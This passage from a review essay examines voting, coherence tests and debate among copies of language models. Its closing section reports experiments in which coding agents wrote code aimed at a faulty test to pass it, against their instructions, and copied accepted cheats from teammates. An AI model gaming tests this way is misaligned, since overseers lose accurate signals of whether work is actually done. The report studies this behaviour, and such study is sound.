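| GPT-4.1 mini | 48% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with reasoning | 42% | 59% | 28% |
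| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's samples agreed most often, but their agreement was the least useful sign that the majority answer was right. The majority was wrong 52% of the time overall, and still wrong 48% of the time when at least 80% of the samples agreed. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated the model's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this. Results were similar in a smaller check on three Claude models. Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Sonnet 4.6, a less powerful model.

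Many of the confident errors recurred when another participant asked the same question with a different prompt. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried the question, usually two or three people. Ding acknowledges that some of these questions may have had faulty answer keys.

Part of the agreement came from the position of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority chose the same answer regardless of its position on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's did so on 35%. Both models picked option D about 15% of the time, whatever it contained.

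Agreement is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In Ding's simulations, stopping once a consensus had formed reduced the number of samples by 60% without increasing errors. This works even if the consensus is wrong, because more samples would not have changed it.

Ding's data can also be used to check whether a fixed tendency toward certain answers on each question is enough to explain wrong majorities. For each wrong majority, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated independent draws at those rates. Agreement in the simulated wrong majorities was 81–93% as high as in the real ones on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME.

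The shortfall on AIME could come from the participants' different prompts. If each prompt shifts the model's odds of giving each answer, samples that share a prompt will agree more than the pooled rates predict. A simulation that allowed for such shifts more than made up the shortfall. Zhang and colleagues then sampled five open models using a fixed procedure, and independent draws reproduced nearly all the agreement on both GPQA and AIME. Because both the models and the procedure changed, we can't tell which change removed the shortfall. But the result fits the theory that copies reach the same wrong answer simply because each has the same odds of giving it.

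### One model's samples against a mixed crowd

If copies of a model share a bias, sampling them at a higher temperature should help less than adding a different model. *Wisdom of the Machines* (Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches by having three models from different companies, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2-VL-72B and Llama-3.2-11B, estimate the weights of 100 people and 100 small objects from photographs. Each model gave 15 estimates per image at each of five temperatures, and the researchers also collected estimates at temperature 0. They combined the estimates by taking the median, which did better than the mean because a few wild guesses affect it less.

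Repeated samples from one model were barely more accurate than its single answer at temperature 0, and they cost more. The median of one temperature-0 answer from each of the three models had the lowest average error for its cost, and adding samples at other temperatures did not significantly improve it. In one example, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2 underestimated a person's weight and Llama overestimated it, so the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. More samples from GPT-4o-mini alone would mostly have repeated its underestimate.

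The three-model median beat 68% of individual estimates, averaged over these tasks and a third, which was to estimate the prices of 100 Amazon products. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because the middle of three different estimates can never be the furthest from the truth, so it always does at least as well as a typical one of the three. The comparison with repeated sampling is more informative, though it covers only three fairly weak models and one kind of task. Talebirad and colleagues also found that a single model sometimes beat the mixed crowd, but none did so consistently across the tasks.

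Better information sometimes helped more than either kind of crowd. When the prompt included the product's title as well as its photograph, the mixed crowd's average error on prices fell from 88% of the true price to 45%. Adding a person's height or an object's dimensions made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that a title identifies the product, which a photograph may not, while a person's build is still uncertain when their height is known.

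## Tests of transitivity, preference reversal and probability rules

Unlike an accuracy test, a coherence test needs only linked questions, not an answer key. Researchers might ask a model to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C, and then check whether one ranking could produce all three answers. If they ask each question only once, they can find a conflict but can't tell whether it is random, in which case a vote would remove it, or shared by every copy. To tell the difference, they must repeat each question many times or read the model's probabilities directly.

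Several experiments ask a model the same question repeatedly, but only one of those covered here combines the answers and tests the result. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) averaged 15 answers to every question. The other experiments at best report how often a model gave each answer, so a reader has to infer what an ensemble would do.

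### Choices between gambles

In a 2025 experiment on ten Llama models, Song and colleagues used five sets of gambles from earlier research on whether people's choices are transitive. Within each set, gambles with a better chance of winning had smaller prizes. One set ranged from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each model compared every pair of gambles within a set in both orders, in six wordings and with ten random seeds. The ten models made 60,000 choices in total.

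For each of the 300 combinations of AI model, gamble set and wording, the researchers compared weak stochastic transitivity with a statistical model that placed no restriction on the choices. The data were at least three times as likely without the restriction in only one case. In ten cases, the choices failed a second test, which checked whether they could come from a mixture of rankings. All 11 failures came from versions that Meta had tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven of them came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

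This suggests that a large vote among copies of these models would rarely cycle, but the evidence is weaker than the number of failures implies. Song and colleagues pooled the results from both orders of each pair, so a model that always picked the first-named gamble would have chosen each gamble exactly half the time. Those frequencies fit an even mixture of all possible rankings, so the model would have passed the mixture test easily without having any preference between gambles. The untuned models' choices consistently fitted the mixture best, and some of these models may have passed this way.

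The Llama 2 and 3 models are also long obsolete. The same group tested 20 models in 2026 and found substantial violations in many of them.

### Moral choices by newer models

*Do large language models rank moral values?* applied similar tests to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick, all with reasoning switched off. The models read two short descriptions of bad behaviour and chose which was morally worse. The descriptions came in six sets of seven, and each act in a set violated a different principle, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The models saw every pair within a set in both orders, so each model produced 12 groups of 21 comparisons.

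The researchers read the probabilities that each model gave to "1" and "2" as its next token, rather than sampling answers. The frequencies in an unlimited number of one-token answers would approach these probabilities, so the researchers could calculate the outcome of an unlimited vote. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 of the 60 groups, so in the other 24 an unlimited vote would produce at least one cycle. GPT-5.2 satisfied the condition in ten of its 12 groups and Llama 4 in only four. Chance would produce far fewer than 36, since coin flips for the 21 comparisons in a group would form a ranking only about once in 400 attempts.

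Coherent groups often contradicted each other. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or the cycles, in 26 of 30 cases. In one order, Grok's choices ranked swerving a car to run over a squirrel as the worst of seven acts. In the other order, it was only sixth worst, behind cancelling a blind date after seeing the woman and sponsoring a bake sale for a husband's rival team. Gemini's ranking of another set was almost completely reversed. The result of a vote would therefore depend on the order in which the copies read the descriptions.

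When the researchers averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 groups, four of the five models produced a ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. They call this an artefact of averaging and say that the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones. Their detailed results contradict the second claim, because GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth set in both orders. Their general warning about averaging is still sound. Averaging the two orders of one pair is a reasonable way to cancel a position bias, but averaging the squirrel scenario with one about a teacher who hits a pupil's hand with a ruler mixes different questions. The study did both, so it doesn't show which of them removed the cycles.

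A newer model doesn't necessarily have a single ranking, either. In the experiment by Chawla and colleagues, their statistical model needed only one ranking to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices about moral dilemmas, city populations and isotopes, but about three to describe its choices between jokes. For the older Gemma 3 12B, it needed about two for the moral dilemmas and one for the jokes.

### Cycles in judging summaries

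In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four models compared eight summaries of each of 30 news articles, each model judging every pair on four criteria, including fluency and relevance. On average, only 0.8% to 4.1% of the sets of three summaries formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the articles had at least one cycle, depending on the model and the criterion.

These figures are consistent because eight summaries contain 56 sets of three, and a single cycle puts an article in the higher count. A rate of 0.8% is about one cycle for every two articles, and a rate of 4.1% is a little over two cycles per article. In the worst case, Mistral Small's choices on one article formed 17 cycles. Eight items can form at most 20, and coin flips would produce 14 on average.

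Gupta and Kumar describe the pattern in one place as "not random noise" and in another as "sparse noise rather than systematic directional bias". They support the second description by noting that forcing the choices into the nearest ranking didn't bring them closer to human rankings. But that test measures agreement with people, and a cycle could recur in every copy and still make little difference to the result.

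Separating noise from shared cycles would have required many answers per pair. The experiment used three calls per pair, which is too few to distinguish a near-tie from a firm preference and can't be divided evenly between the two orders. The experiment doesn't establish that near-ties caused the cycles, but this is plausible, since the summaries were almost all fluent and fluency produced some of the highest rates of affected articles. If near-ties were the cause, voting would remove most of the cycles, though it might take hundreds of copies.

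### When a third option reverses a choice

Lone ants in Sasaki and Pratt's experiment changed their preference between two nests after encountering a decoy. PrefGraph's *Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, part of the documentation for a software package that checks choices for consistency, reports similar reversals in GPT-4o-mini. For a job applicant with five years of Python experience and no computer science degree, the model chose a phone screen over putting the applicant on hold. When automatic rejection was added to the options, it chose to put the applicant on hold.

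At temperature 0, the model made 37 such reversals, 15 of them in job screening, across 250 combinations of a case and a prompt. When it answered each question 20 times at temperature 0.7, only 8% to 12% of the lists of options got mixed answers. The documentation concludes that the inconsistency is "structural, not noise".

That may be right, but it doesn't follow from these totals. Reversals were uncommon too, and they may have occurred mainly on the lists that drew mixed answers. Showing that a reversal is shared would require the same preference to flip while nearly all the copies agreed on each list. The model is old and the source is limited, but the problem matters for ensembles because every copy in an ordinary vote reads the full list, including the decoy.

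### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people often choose a safer bet over a riskier one but put a higher price on the riskier one, which is called a preference reversal. A typical pair might be an 80% chance of $10 and a 20% chance of $40, which are each worth $8 on average.

A preregistered experiment from May 2026 tested for this pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of bets, plus eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better, as a check. Each model was tested with three prompt formats at its lowest and highest reasoning settings. In separate calls, the model chose between the bets, priced the safer one and priced the riskier one, with ten samples of each, for a total of 25,920 calls across the four models.

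The experiment measured how often a randomly drawn choice would conflict with a randomly drawn pair of prices. Suppose the model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time. It prices the riskier bet higher 60% of the time and the safer bet higher 30% of the time, with ties in the remaining 10%. Splitting the ties evenly, the safer bet has the higher price 35% of the time. A conflict occurs if the model chooses the safer bet and prices the riskier one higher, or the other way round:

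0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59

Single answers therefore conflict 59% of the time. If one group of copies votes on which bet to choose and another votes on which is worth more, with 25 votes on each question, the two majorities conflict about 94% of the time. With unlimited votes they always conflict, because most copies choose the safer bet and most price the riskier one higher.

The model chooses the safer bet 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time. At these frequencies, single choices and single pricings must conflict in at least 45% of pairs, however they are paired. The other 14 points of conflict arise because the choices and prices come from independent runs.

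With the standard prompt, which gave probabilities as decimals, the average conflict rate was 48.4% at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The frequencies made 34.2 and 27.1 percentage points of these rates unavoidable, respectively. Conflicts were rare on the eight check pairs, so the models could compare bets when one was plainly better.

It would be wrong to read 27.1% as the rate at which majorities conflict. Let p be the frequency with which a model chooses the safer bet, q the frequency with which it prices that bet higher, and I the conflict rate for single answers on that pair. Then

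1 − 2I = (1 − 2p)(1 − 2q)

The right-hand side is negative only when p and q lie on opposite sides of one half, which is when the two majorities disagree. With unlimited votes, the majorities therefore conflict on exactly those pairs of bets where single answers conflict more than half the time. If every pair had a conflict rate of 30.7%, the majorities would never conflict. If 61% of pairs had rates just above 50% and the rest had rates of zero, the majorities would conflict on 61% of pairs. The averages are consistent with any share between 0% and 61%. At the lowest reasoning settings, the range is 0% to about 97%. Narrowing these ranges requires the frequencies for each model and pair of bets.

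The averages show that part of the inconsistency is systematic. Of the 30.7 points at the highest settings, 25.4 came from choosing the safer bet but pricing the riskier one higher, and 5.3 came from the opposite conflict. Models therefore chose the safer bet about 20 percentage points more often than they priced it higher. One explanation from research on people is that a choice draws attention to the probability of winning, while a price in dollars draws attention to the size of the prize. If models respond to the two questions in a similar way, every copy asked for a price will lean towards the riskier bet, and adding copies would not remove that lean.

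### Averaging fifteen prices

Ford and colleagues came closest to testing an ensemble. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room, and asked for the most the person would pay for an item. They also showed the models two items with their listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the offers equally attractive.

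The model's answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose it is asked for the most the person would pay for each of two flights, and its answers average $420 for the first and $380 for the second. If both are on sale for $350, the price of the second should have to fall by $40 for the person to find the two offers equally good. If the model is asked how far that price would have to fall and its answers average $10, no single set of values fits all three averages.

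The researchers allowed each item any value, so they assumed nothing about how much legroom or a short walk to work is worth. They did assume that a dollar is worth the same at every price. Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. In the table, misfit is the typical gap between the averaged answers and the best-fitting set of values, as a percentage of the listed prices. The last two columns cover 48 pairs of offers. The first of these counts the pairs on which direct comparison and separate pricing gave significantly different results, and the second counts those on which they clearly favoured opposite offers.

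| Model | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Different results | Opposite offers favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 20 | 1 |

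About two or three of the 48 comparisons would differ significantly by chance, so sampling noise can't explain these results. The averages of 15 copies were still incoherent. For most pairs, the disagreement was about the size of the difference between two offers, and it seldom clearly changed which offer came out ahead. Qwen had the fewest significant differences despite its large misfit on hotels, perhaps because noisy answers make real differences harder to detect.

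Ford and colleagues measured how incoherent an ensemble's averaged answers are. They did not compare the averages with single answers, so we can't tell from their results how much an ensemble improves on one copy. There must be some improvement if the answers vary at all, because averaging reduces the random part of the misfit.

The assumption about money is questionable, since a person on a tight budget might value a dollar differently at different prices. People's stated prices also depend on how they are asked, and the study has no human comparison. Even with these caveats, it would still be a mistake for a system to treat stated prices and direct comparisons as interchangeable. For Claude Opus 4.8, a program that ranked offers by separate prices would clearly pick a different offer from one that used direct comparisons in six of 48 cases.

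### Probabilities that break the rules

Research on probability judgments supports the same conclusion, though mostly indirectly. Andrews reports that Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found systematic incoherence in the judgments of several model families, which newer models have since replaced. Paleka and colleagues (2025) checked logically related forecasts, such as those for an event and its negation, or for two events separately and together. They measured the improvement an adversary could guarantee by exploiting conflicts between the forecasts. Violations were substantial even in models that reasoned at length, and more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

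For example, suppose a model gives event A a probability of 60%, event B 50%, both together 35% and at least one of them 85%. Whatever happens, the number of true statements among "A" and "B" equals the number among "both" and "at least one", so the two pairs of probabilities must have the same total. Here the totals are 110% and 120%. An opponent can buy one-dollar bets on A and on B from the model for $1.10 and sell it one-dollar bets on "both" and "at least one" for $1.20. The payouts cancel, so the opponent keeps ten cents.

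That is 2.5 cents for each dollar at stake, which is how Andrews measures incoherence. The smallest correction that makes all four probabilities coherent is to raise the first two and lower the other two by 2.5 points each. The guaranteed profit per dollar at stake equals the size of the smallest correction in general, by a standard result in linear programming.

An averaged forecast is no more exploitable than its copies are on average. Suppose one copy's answers need corrections of at most two points to become coherent, and another's need at most four. The average of the two corrected sets is coherent, and the average of the original answers is within three points of it. This argument doesn't cover questions about conditional probabilities.

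As with an event and its negation, averaging helps only to the extent that different copies err in different directions. Zhu and Griffiths found systematic incoherence, which suggests that averaging would leave much of it in place, though this is an inference rather than a measurement of an ensemble.

Chadwick and colleagues (2025) observed that an opponent can exploit both incoherent probabilities and cyclic preferences in language models. When preferences are cyclic, voting can make this easier. Suppose each copy accepts each of the three swaps in a money pump 60% of the time. A trader who offers each swap once to a single copy completes the cycle 22% of the time, but if a very large number of copies vote on each swap, the majority almost always accepts all three.

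### Does more reasoning make choices more coherent?

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested the four conditions under which choices between gambles maximise the average of some utility function:

- Completeness requires a definite judgment on every pair. The researchers swapped the order of the options and counted a changed answer as a violation.
- Transitivity rules out cycles.
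- Continuity requires that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome be exactly as good as a middling one. The models chose between a sure $20 and a gamble on $30 or $10, while the chance of the $30 rose in steps of five percentage points. A coherent chooser switches to the gamble once and never switches back.
- Independence requires that adding the same chance of a third outcome to both options leave the preference between them unchanged. Someone who prefers $30 to $20 should also prefer a 67% chance of $30 to a 67% chance of $20, if both otherwise pay $10.

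Across model families, models that reasoned before answering satisfied the conditions more often than those that answered immediately. The researchers scored individual answers and reported no votes, so we can't tell whether reasoning removed random conflicts or shared ones.

Better arithmetic may also explain part of the improvement. In the continuity and independence tests, the prompts told the models to maximise their monetary gain, so nearly every question had a correct answer. A model that works out the average payoff each time will pass both tests. The transitivity test didn't always set a goal, but a model could pass it by answering "Indifferent" every time. When offered a choice between $20 and $30, Qwen3-4B reasoned that it should answer "Indifferent" because an AI can't receive money, but it finally chose the $30.

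In the preference-reversal experiment, raising the reasoning setting reduced conflicts in all four models, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. The average drop was 17.7 percentage points, of which 7.1 came from the part that the answer frequencies forced and 10.6 from the part due to independent variation between runs. The forced part made up 71% of the conflicts at the lowest settings and 88% at the highest. More reasoning seems to have removed some of the conflicts that taking more samples would also have removed, and to have left ones that sampling is less able to get rid of.

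These percentages are approximate because, with ten samples per question, the estimate of the forced part is too high when answers vary a lot. A model that chose and priced at random would appear to have about 16 points of forced conflict. Answers varied more at the lowest settings, so the error is larger there, and the true drop in forced conflict may be smaller than 7.1 points. The highest settings also produced about ten times as much visible text on average, but longer answers can't fully explain the fall in conflicts, since Gemini's conflicts fell while its visible answers became slightly shorter.

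Some pairs of bets had almost equal average payoffs, so working out the averages would not settle many of these choices. That may be why reasoning helped less here than Tak and colleagues' results suggest.

The same tension appears in Tak and colleagues' own experiments. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-4B usually chose whichever gamble had the higher average payoff. But when the researchers asked it to price goods such as a mug and a notebook, its selling price averaged $5.17 and its buying price averaged $7.89. A trader could buy the goods from the model and sell them straight back for an average profit of $2.72 an item. People usually make the opposite mistake and ask more for something they own than they would pay to buy it.

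## Experiments on debate and other interaction between copies

Copies in a debate can revise their answers after reading one another's, so the group could in principle correct an error that most of its members started with. Du and colleagues developed multi-agent debate in the hope that it would do this. Two copies that make mistakes at different steps of a calculation can each notice the other's mistake, and a copy that has invented a fact may drop it when no other copy repeats it. According to MIT News, the researchers warned that models might struggle with very long transcripts and might not be very good critics.

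A debate usually ends with a vote, however. If a debate among five copies beats a single copy, the vote may deserve the credit.

### Debate against a plain vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting. They ran five copies of a model and compared a vote on the opening answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. In the debates, either every copy read all the others' answers, each copy read only some of them (a "sparse" arrangement), or a single copy collected the answers and wrote the update (a centralized one). The experiments used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and seven tests of 100 to 300 questions each.

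For each model, the table shows the debate with the highest average. Both debates lasted two rounds. Qwen's copies read all the answers, and Llama's used the sparse arrangement.

| Test | Qwen, one copy | Qwen, debate | Qwen, vote | Llama, one copy | Llama, debate | Llama, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4% | 76.0% | 99.0% | 73.2% | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Grade-school math | 87.1% | 88.7% | 94.0% | 73.9% | 81.3% | 87.3% |
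| Professional medicine | 78.7% | 80.5% | 79.4% | 74.4% | 80.2% | 82.0% |
| Formal logic | 49.1% | 55.6% | 54.0% | 37.9% | 46.8% | 51.6% |
| Completing a passage | 78.8% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 62.7% | 67.7% | 69.3% |
| Common sense | 81.5% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 67.7% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| Picking the better reply | 47.7% | 49.7% | 48.7% | 44.4% | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| Average | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

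The vote scored higher on average than debate for both models, even though a two-round debate uses 15 answers per question and the vote used only five. Picking the best of nine debate set-ups after seeing the results also favours debate. Longer debates did worse, with Qwen's average falling from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five. Choi and colleagues cite other researchers who found that extra rounds can lower performance.

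Qwen's gap between the vote and the debate comes entirely from the two calculation tests. On the other five, the debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, a difference too small to mean much with this many questions. With Llama, the vote scored higher on every test except picking the better reply. With three copies of GPT-4, the vote and the best debate scored within one point of each other on all four tests that Choi and colleagues tried. So the results support the claim that debate adds little to a vote more strongly than the claim that it does harm.

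Earlier studies had found that debate beats voting, and part of the disagreement may come from how a program extracts the final answers. Choi and colleagues told every copy to end with its answer in a fixed format. When they instead scored Qwen's grade-school math with Du and colleagues' method, debate got 75.3% and voting got 67.0%. A single copy's score dropped from 87.1% to 66.2%, so the older method must have marked many right answers as wrong. Debate might then raise the score simply because the copies settle on a format that the program can read. This result covers one model on one test and doesn't prove that the original gains were spurious.

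### The martingale argument

To explain why debate adds so little, Choi and colleagues describe each copy as holding a weight for every possible answer. The copy gives each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After reading a round of answers, the copy adds one to an answer's weight for each copy that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose five copies each start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 11 and 4, and each copy's chance of being right rises to 73%. If only one does, the weights become 7 and 8, and the chance falls to 47%. On average, three of the five are right, which gives weights of 9 and 6, or 60% again. The chance of a right answer can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays at 60%. A process with this property is called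 a martingale.

The martingale describes a single copy, but the final vote can be slightly less accurate than a vote without the debate. All five copies add the same counts, so their next answers are correlated, and an unlucky first round pushes them all toward a wrong answer. In the example, a vote on the opening answers is right 68.3% of the time, and a vote after one round of debate is right 67.5% of the time. With 101 copies, the figures are 98% and about 94%.

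Real debates only roughly follow this pattern. Choi and colleagues describe the copies' average accuracy as essentially flat from round to round, and for Qwen that is true of four tests. On the other three, accuracy fell between the first and fifth rounds, by 4.6 points on arithmetic, 4.5 on grade-school math and 8.9 on formal logic. Qwen's accuracy on arithmetic had already dropped much further, from 81% when the copies worked alone to 54% in the first round of debate, which the counting model does not predict. One possible cause, which the study did not test, is the 512-token limit on answers, since a copy could use up its space discussing the others' work before it stated a result.

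A more direct check fitted better. The researchers took debates on formal logic at a given stage, ran the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy afterwards with the accuracy before. Across six such comparisons, accuracy changed by at most 2.3 points.

### What the model leaves out

By the accompanying theorem on voting, a large enough vote almost always succeeds if the right answer is the one that copies give most often. This is Condorcet's condition extended to more than two answers, and the previous experiments on voting show how often it fails. When it fails, debate does better than voting alone instead of worse. If the weights start at 4 on the right answer and 6 on the wrong one, a vote of 101 copies is right 2% of the time before a round of debate and about 6% after it. Debate does better here only because it is less reliable at finding the majority's answer, which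 is wrong.

The model also assumes that copies count answers without judging the arguments for them, so a careful proof has the same influence as a lucky guess. This leaves out the benefit that Du and colleagues hoped for. If copies can recognise a good argument, those that are wrong should change their answers more readily than those that are right.

The harder the question, the less readily wrong copies need to switch, relative to right ones, for debate to raise accuracy. Suppose that in each round a share a of the wrong copies switch to the right answer and a share b of the right copies switch away from it. If 80% of copies begin right, accuracy rises only when 0.2 × a is greater than 0.8 × b, so wrong copies must be more than four times as likely to switch as right ones. If only 20% begin right, debate helps unless the right copies are at least four times as likely to switch as the wrong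 ones. Debate therefore tends to look better on hard questions, even if the copies judge arguments no better there. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found this tendency across 62 sets of questions in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026).

The proof also requires a fixed list of possible answers. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) points out that creative writing doesn't come from such a list, so the theorem doesn't rule out debate improving it. But this isn't evidence that debate does improve it. When Choi and colleagues had copies of Qwen summarise 30 news articles, overlap with reference summaries was 0.28 for the best single copy and still 0.28 after three rounds of debate.

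### Different models and different roles

Debate may work especially poorly between copies of a model. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, showed mathematically that when models have similar abilities or give similar responses, a debate can become static and converge to the majority's opinion. If that opinion is a shared misconception, the debate confirms it. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reports that Estornell and Liu call this the "tyranny of the majority", and notes that most studies of this kind of debate nevertheless use one underlying model or several of similar ability.

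*The Value of Variance* finds that uncertainty within and between agents reliably indicates when a debate is failing. But if every copy firmly held the same misconception, the copies would disagree very little, so their disagreement would give little warning.

The obvious remedy is to mix different models. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues that researchers overvalue debate in its current form, but calls a mixture of models a "universal antidote" that consistently improves existing debate formats. The improvement may not come from discussion at all, though. Different models share fewer errors than copies do, so mixing models should also improve a plain vote.

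Giving copies different roles takes fewer resources, but the evidence for it is weaker. Choi and colleagues told copies of Qwen to answer medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and so on. The best debate scored 84.2% and the vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. On grade-school math, with a lawyer and an economist among the roles, the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate 89.0%.

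Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, attribute the failures of debate to its rules. Agents that compete to win produce misleading arguments, and agents that seek agreement discard useful disagreements too early. A collaborative format did better than either at tasks such as finding errors, but the tests paired different models, so the result may not apply to copies of the same model.

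### Attempts to break the martingale

If debate neither raises nor lowers accuracy on average, it needs something that favours correct answers. Choi and colleagues first tried a rule under which any copy that reached the right answer kept it for good. Qwen's average rose to as much as 83.6%, but someone has to know the right answer to apply the rule. They then tried two rules that used the majority's answer in place of the right one. Copies kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority under one rule, and adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time under the other. Both rules brought the average to about 76%, just short of the plain vote, as one would expect from rules that make a debate behave more like a vote.

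Zhu and colleagues instead have each copy state its confidence from 0 to 10, and the other copies give more weight to more confident answers. Suppose 60% of answers are right, and the right answers have an average confidence of 8 and the wrong ones 6. The right answers then supply two thirds of the total weight (4.8 out of 7.2), and the copies move towards them. The researchers proved that expected accuracy rises whenever confidence goes with correctness. When the copies share a misconception, though, the confident ones are wrong, and the same rule moves the group towards the wrong answer faster.

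Models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues used questions with known answers to train theirs to report confidence accurately and to use the confidence that other copies reported. They also drew ten opening answers and started the debate from five chosen to be as varied as possible. Together, the two methods beat an ordinary vote in all 16 comparisons, by 0.2 to 7.1 points, mostly two or three. Zhu and colleagues did not report a vote among the trained copies, so some of the gain may come from the training itself.

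The effect of varied openings is some of the better evidence that copies in a debate do more than count answers. If eight of ten answers are right and the other two are wrong in different ways, picking the most varied five keeps both wrong answers and only three right ones. That lowers the right answer's share from 80% to 60%, which should hurt copies that only count. Yet with no extra training, varied openings raised the accuracy of Qwen's debates from 84.7% to 92.0% on grade-school math and from 72.7% to 83.6% on common-sense questions. There was practically no gain on GPQA, where the debates got about a third of the questions right, or on an easier set of science questions, where they got 88%, so difficulty alone doesn't explain where varied openings help.

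Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claims for debate in *Breaking the Martingale Curse*. On questions from six benchmarks that a single agent consistently failed, ordinary debate scored 22.1% and a vote 14.0%. This doesn't justify their claim that the result "decisively refutes" the view that debate is unnecessary, because the choice of questions heavily favours debate. When nearly all the opening answers are wrong, almost any change in the score will be an improvement, and guessing at random among four options would score 25%. The test also leaves out the questions on which debate might talk copies out of a right answer.

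In one example from Liu and colleagues, the task is to make a humorous edit of the name "the jam". Most of the copies choose "the ham", but the answer key lists "the jar". They treat the copies' choice as a shared hallucination, but many people would surely choose "the ham" too.

In the researchers' own method, each copy predicts what the others believe before seeing their arguments. Copies that predict well gain influence, and the gains multiply over rounds. Like the surprisingly popular rule, this method needs an informed minority. Copies of one model are unlikely to include one, so the researchers created one by setting most copies to give the model's most likely answer and giving a few a critical persona and more random sampling.

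With GPT-4o-mini and three rounds, the paper reports an average of 49.9%, against 29.6% for the best ordinary debate. The six scores behind that figure average 43.3%, which is still a large gain. But the scores vary erratically with the number of rounds, which is hard to reconcile with a theorem that debate progresses steadily towards the truth. On one logic test, GPT-4o-mini got 20.0% after two rounds, 37.7% after three and 20.6% after five. On medical questions, a larger Qwen model got 69.7%, 27.1% and 42.3% for the same numbers of rounds.

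A gentler approach is to debate only when it seems likely to help. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proposes this, with a leader that keeps control of the answer while supporters offer criticism. The unequal roles break the symmetry that the martingale proof needs. Whether they move the debate towards the correct answer still depends on how well the leader can tell sound criticism from bad.

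### How interaction spreads bad behaviour

Copies of a model that would rarely go wrong alone can do so together once they see one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them copies of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents wrote programs and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions, but they did not debate.

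Each programming problem included one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any task they could not complete. Cheating meant writing code aimed at the faulty test in order to pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

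At those rates, three agents working alone would all cheat about 0.03% of the time, and three that had each seen an accepted cheat would all cheat about 83% of the time, even though the weights are identical in both cases. The copies share a readiness to follow an example, so the record leads them to fail together, and a vote among them would then endorse the cheat.

The comparison between 94% and 4% is not conclusive, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. The 44% is high probably because the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 lone agents who were told this cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who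 had an empty record and were not told this.

Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. The record showed them both a method that worked and what the team would tolerate. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, the share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents in those networks followed the rule.

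Honest messages also spread. In one experiment without labels, a teammate's warning in the team chat cut the number of cheaters from 54 of 84 to 18. Warnings were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted into the record, when 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

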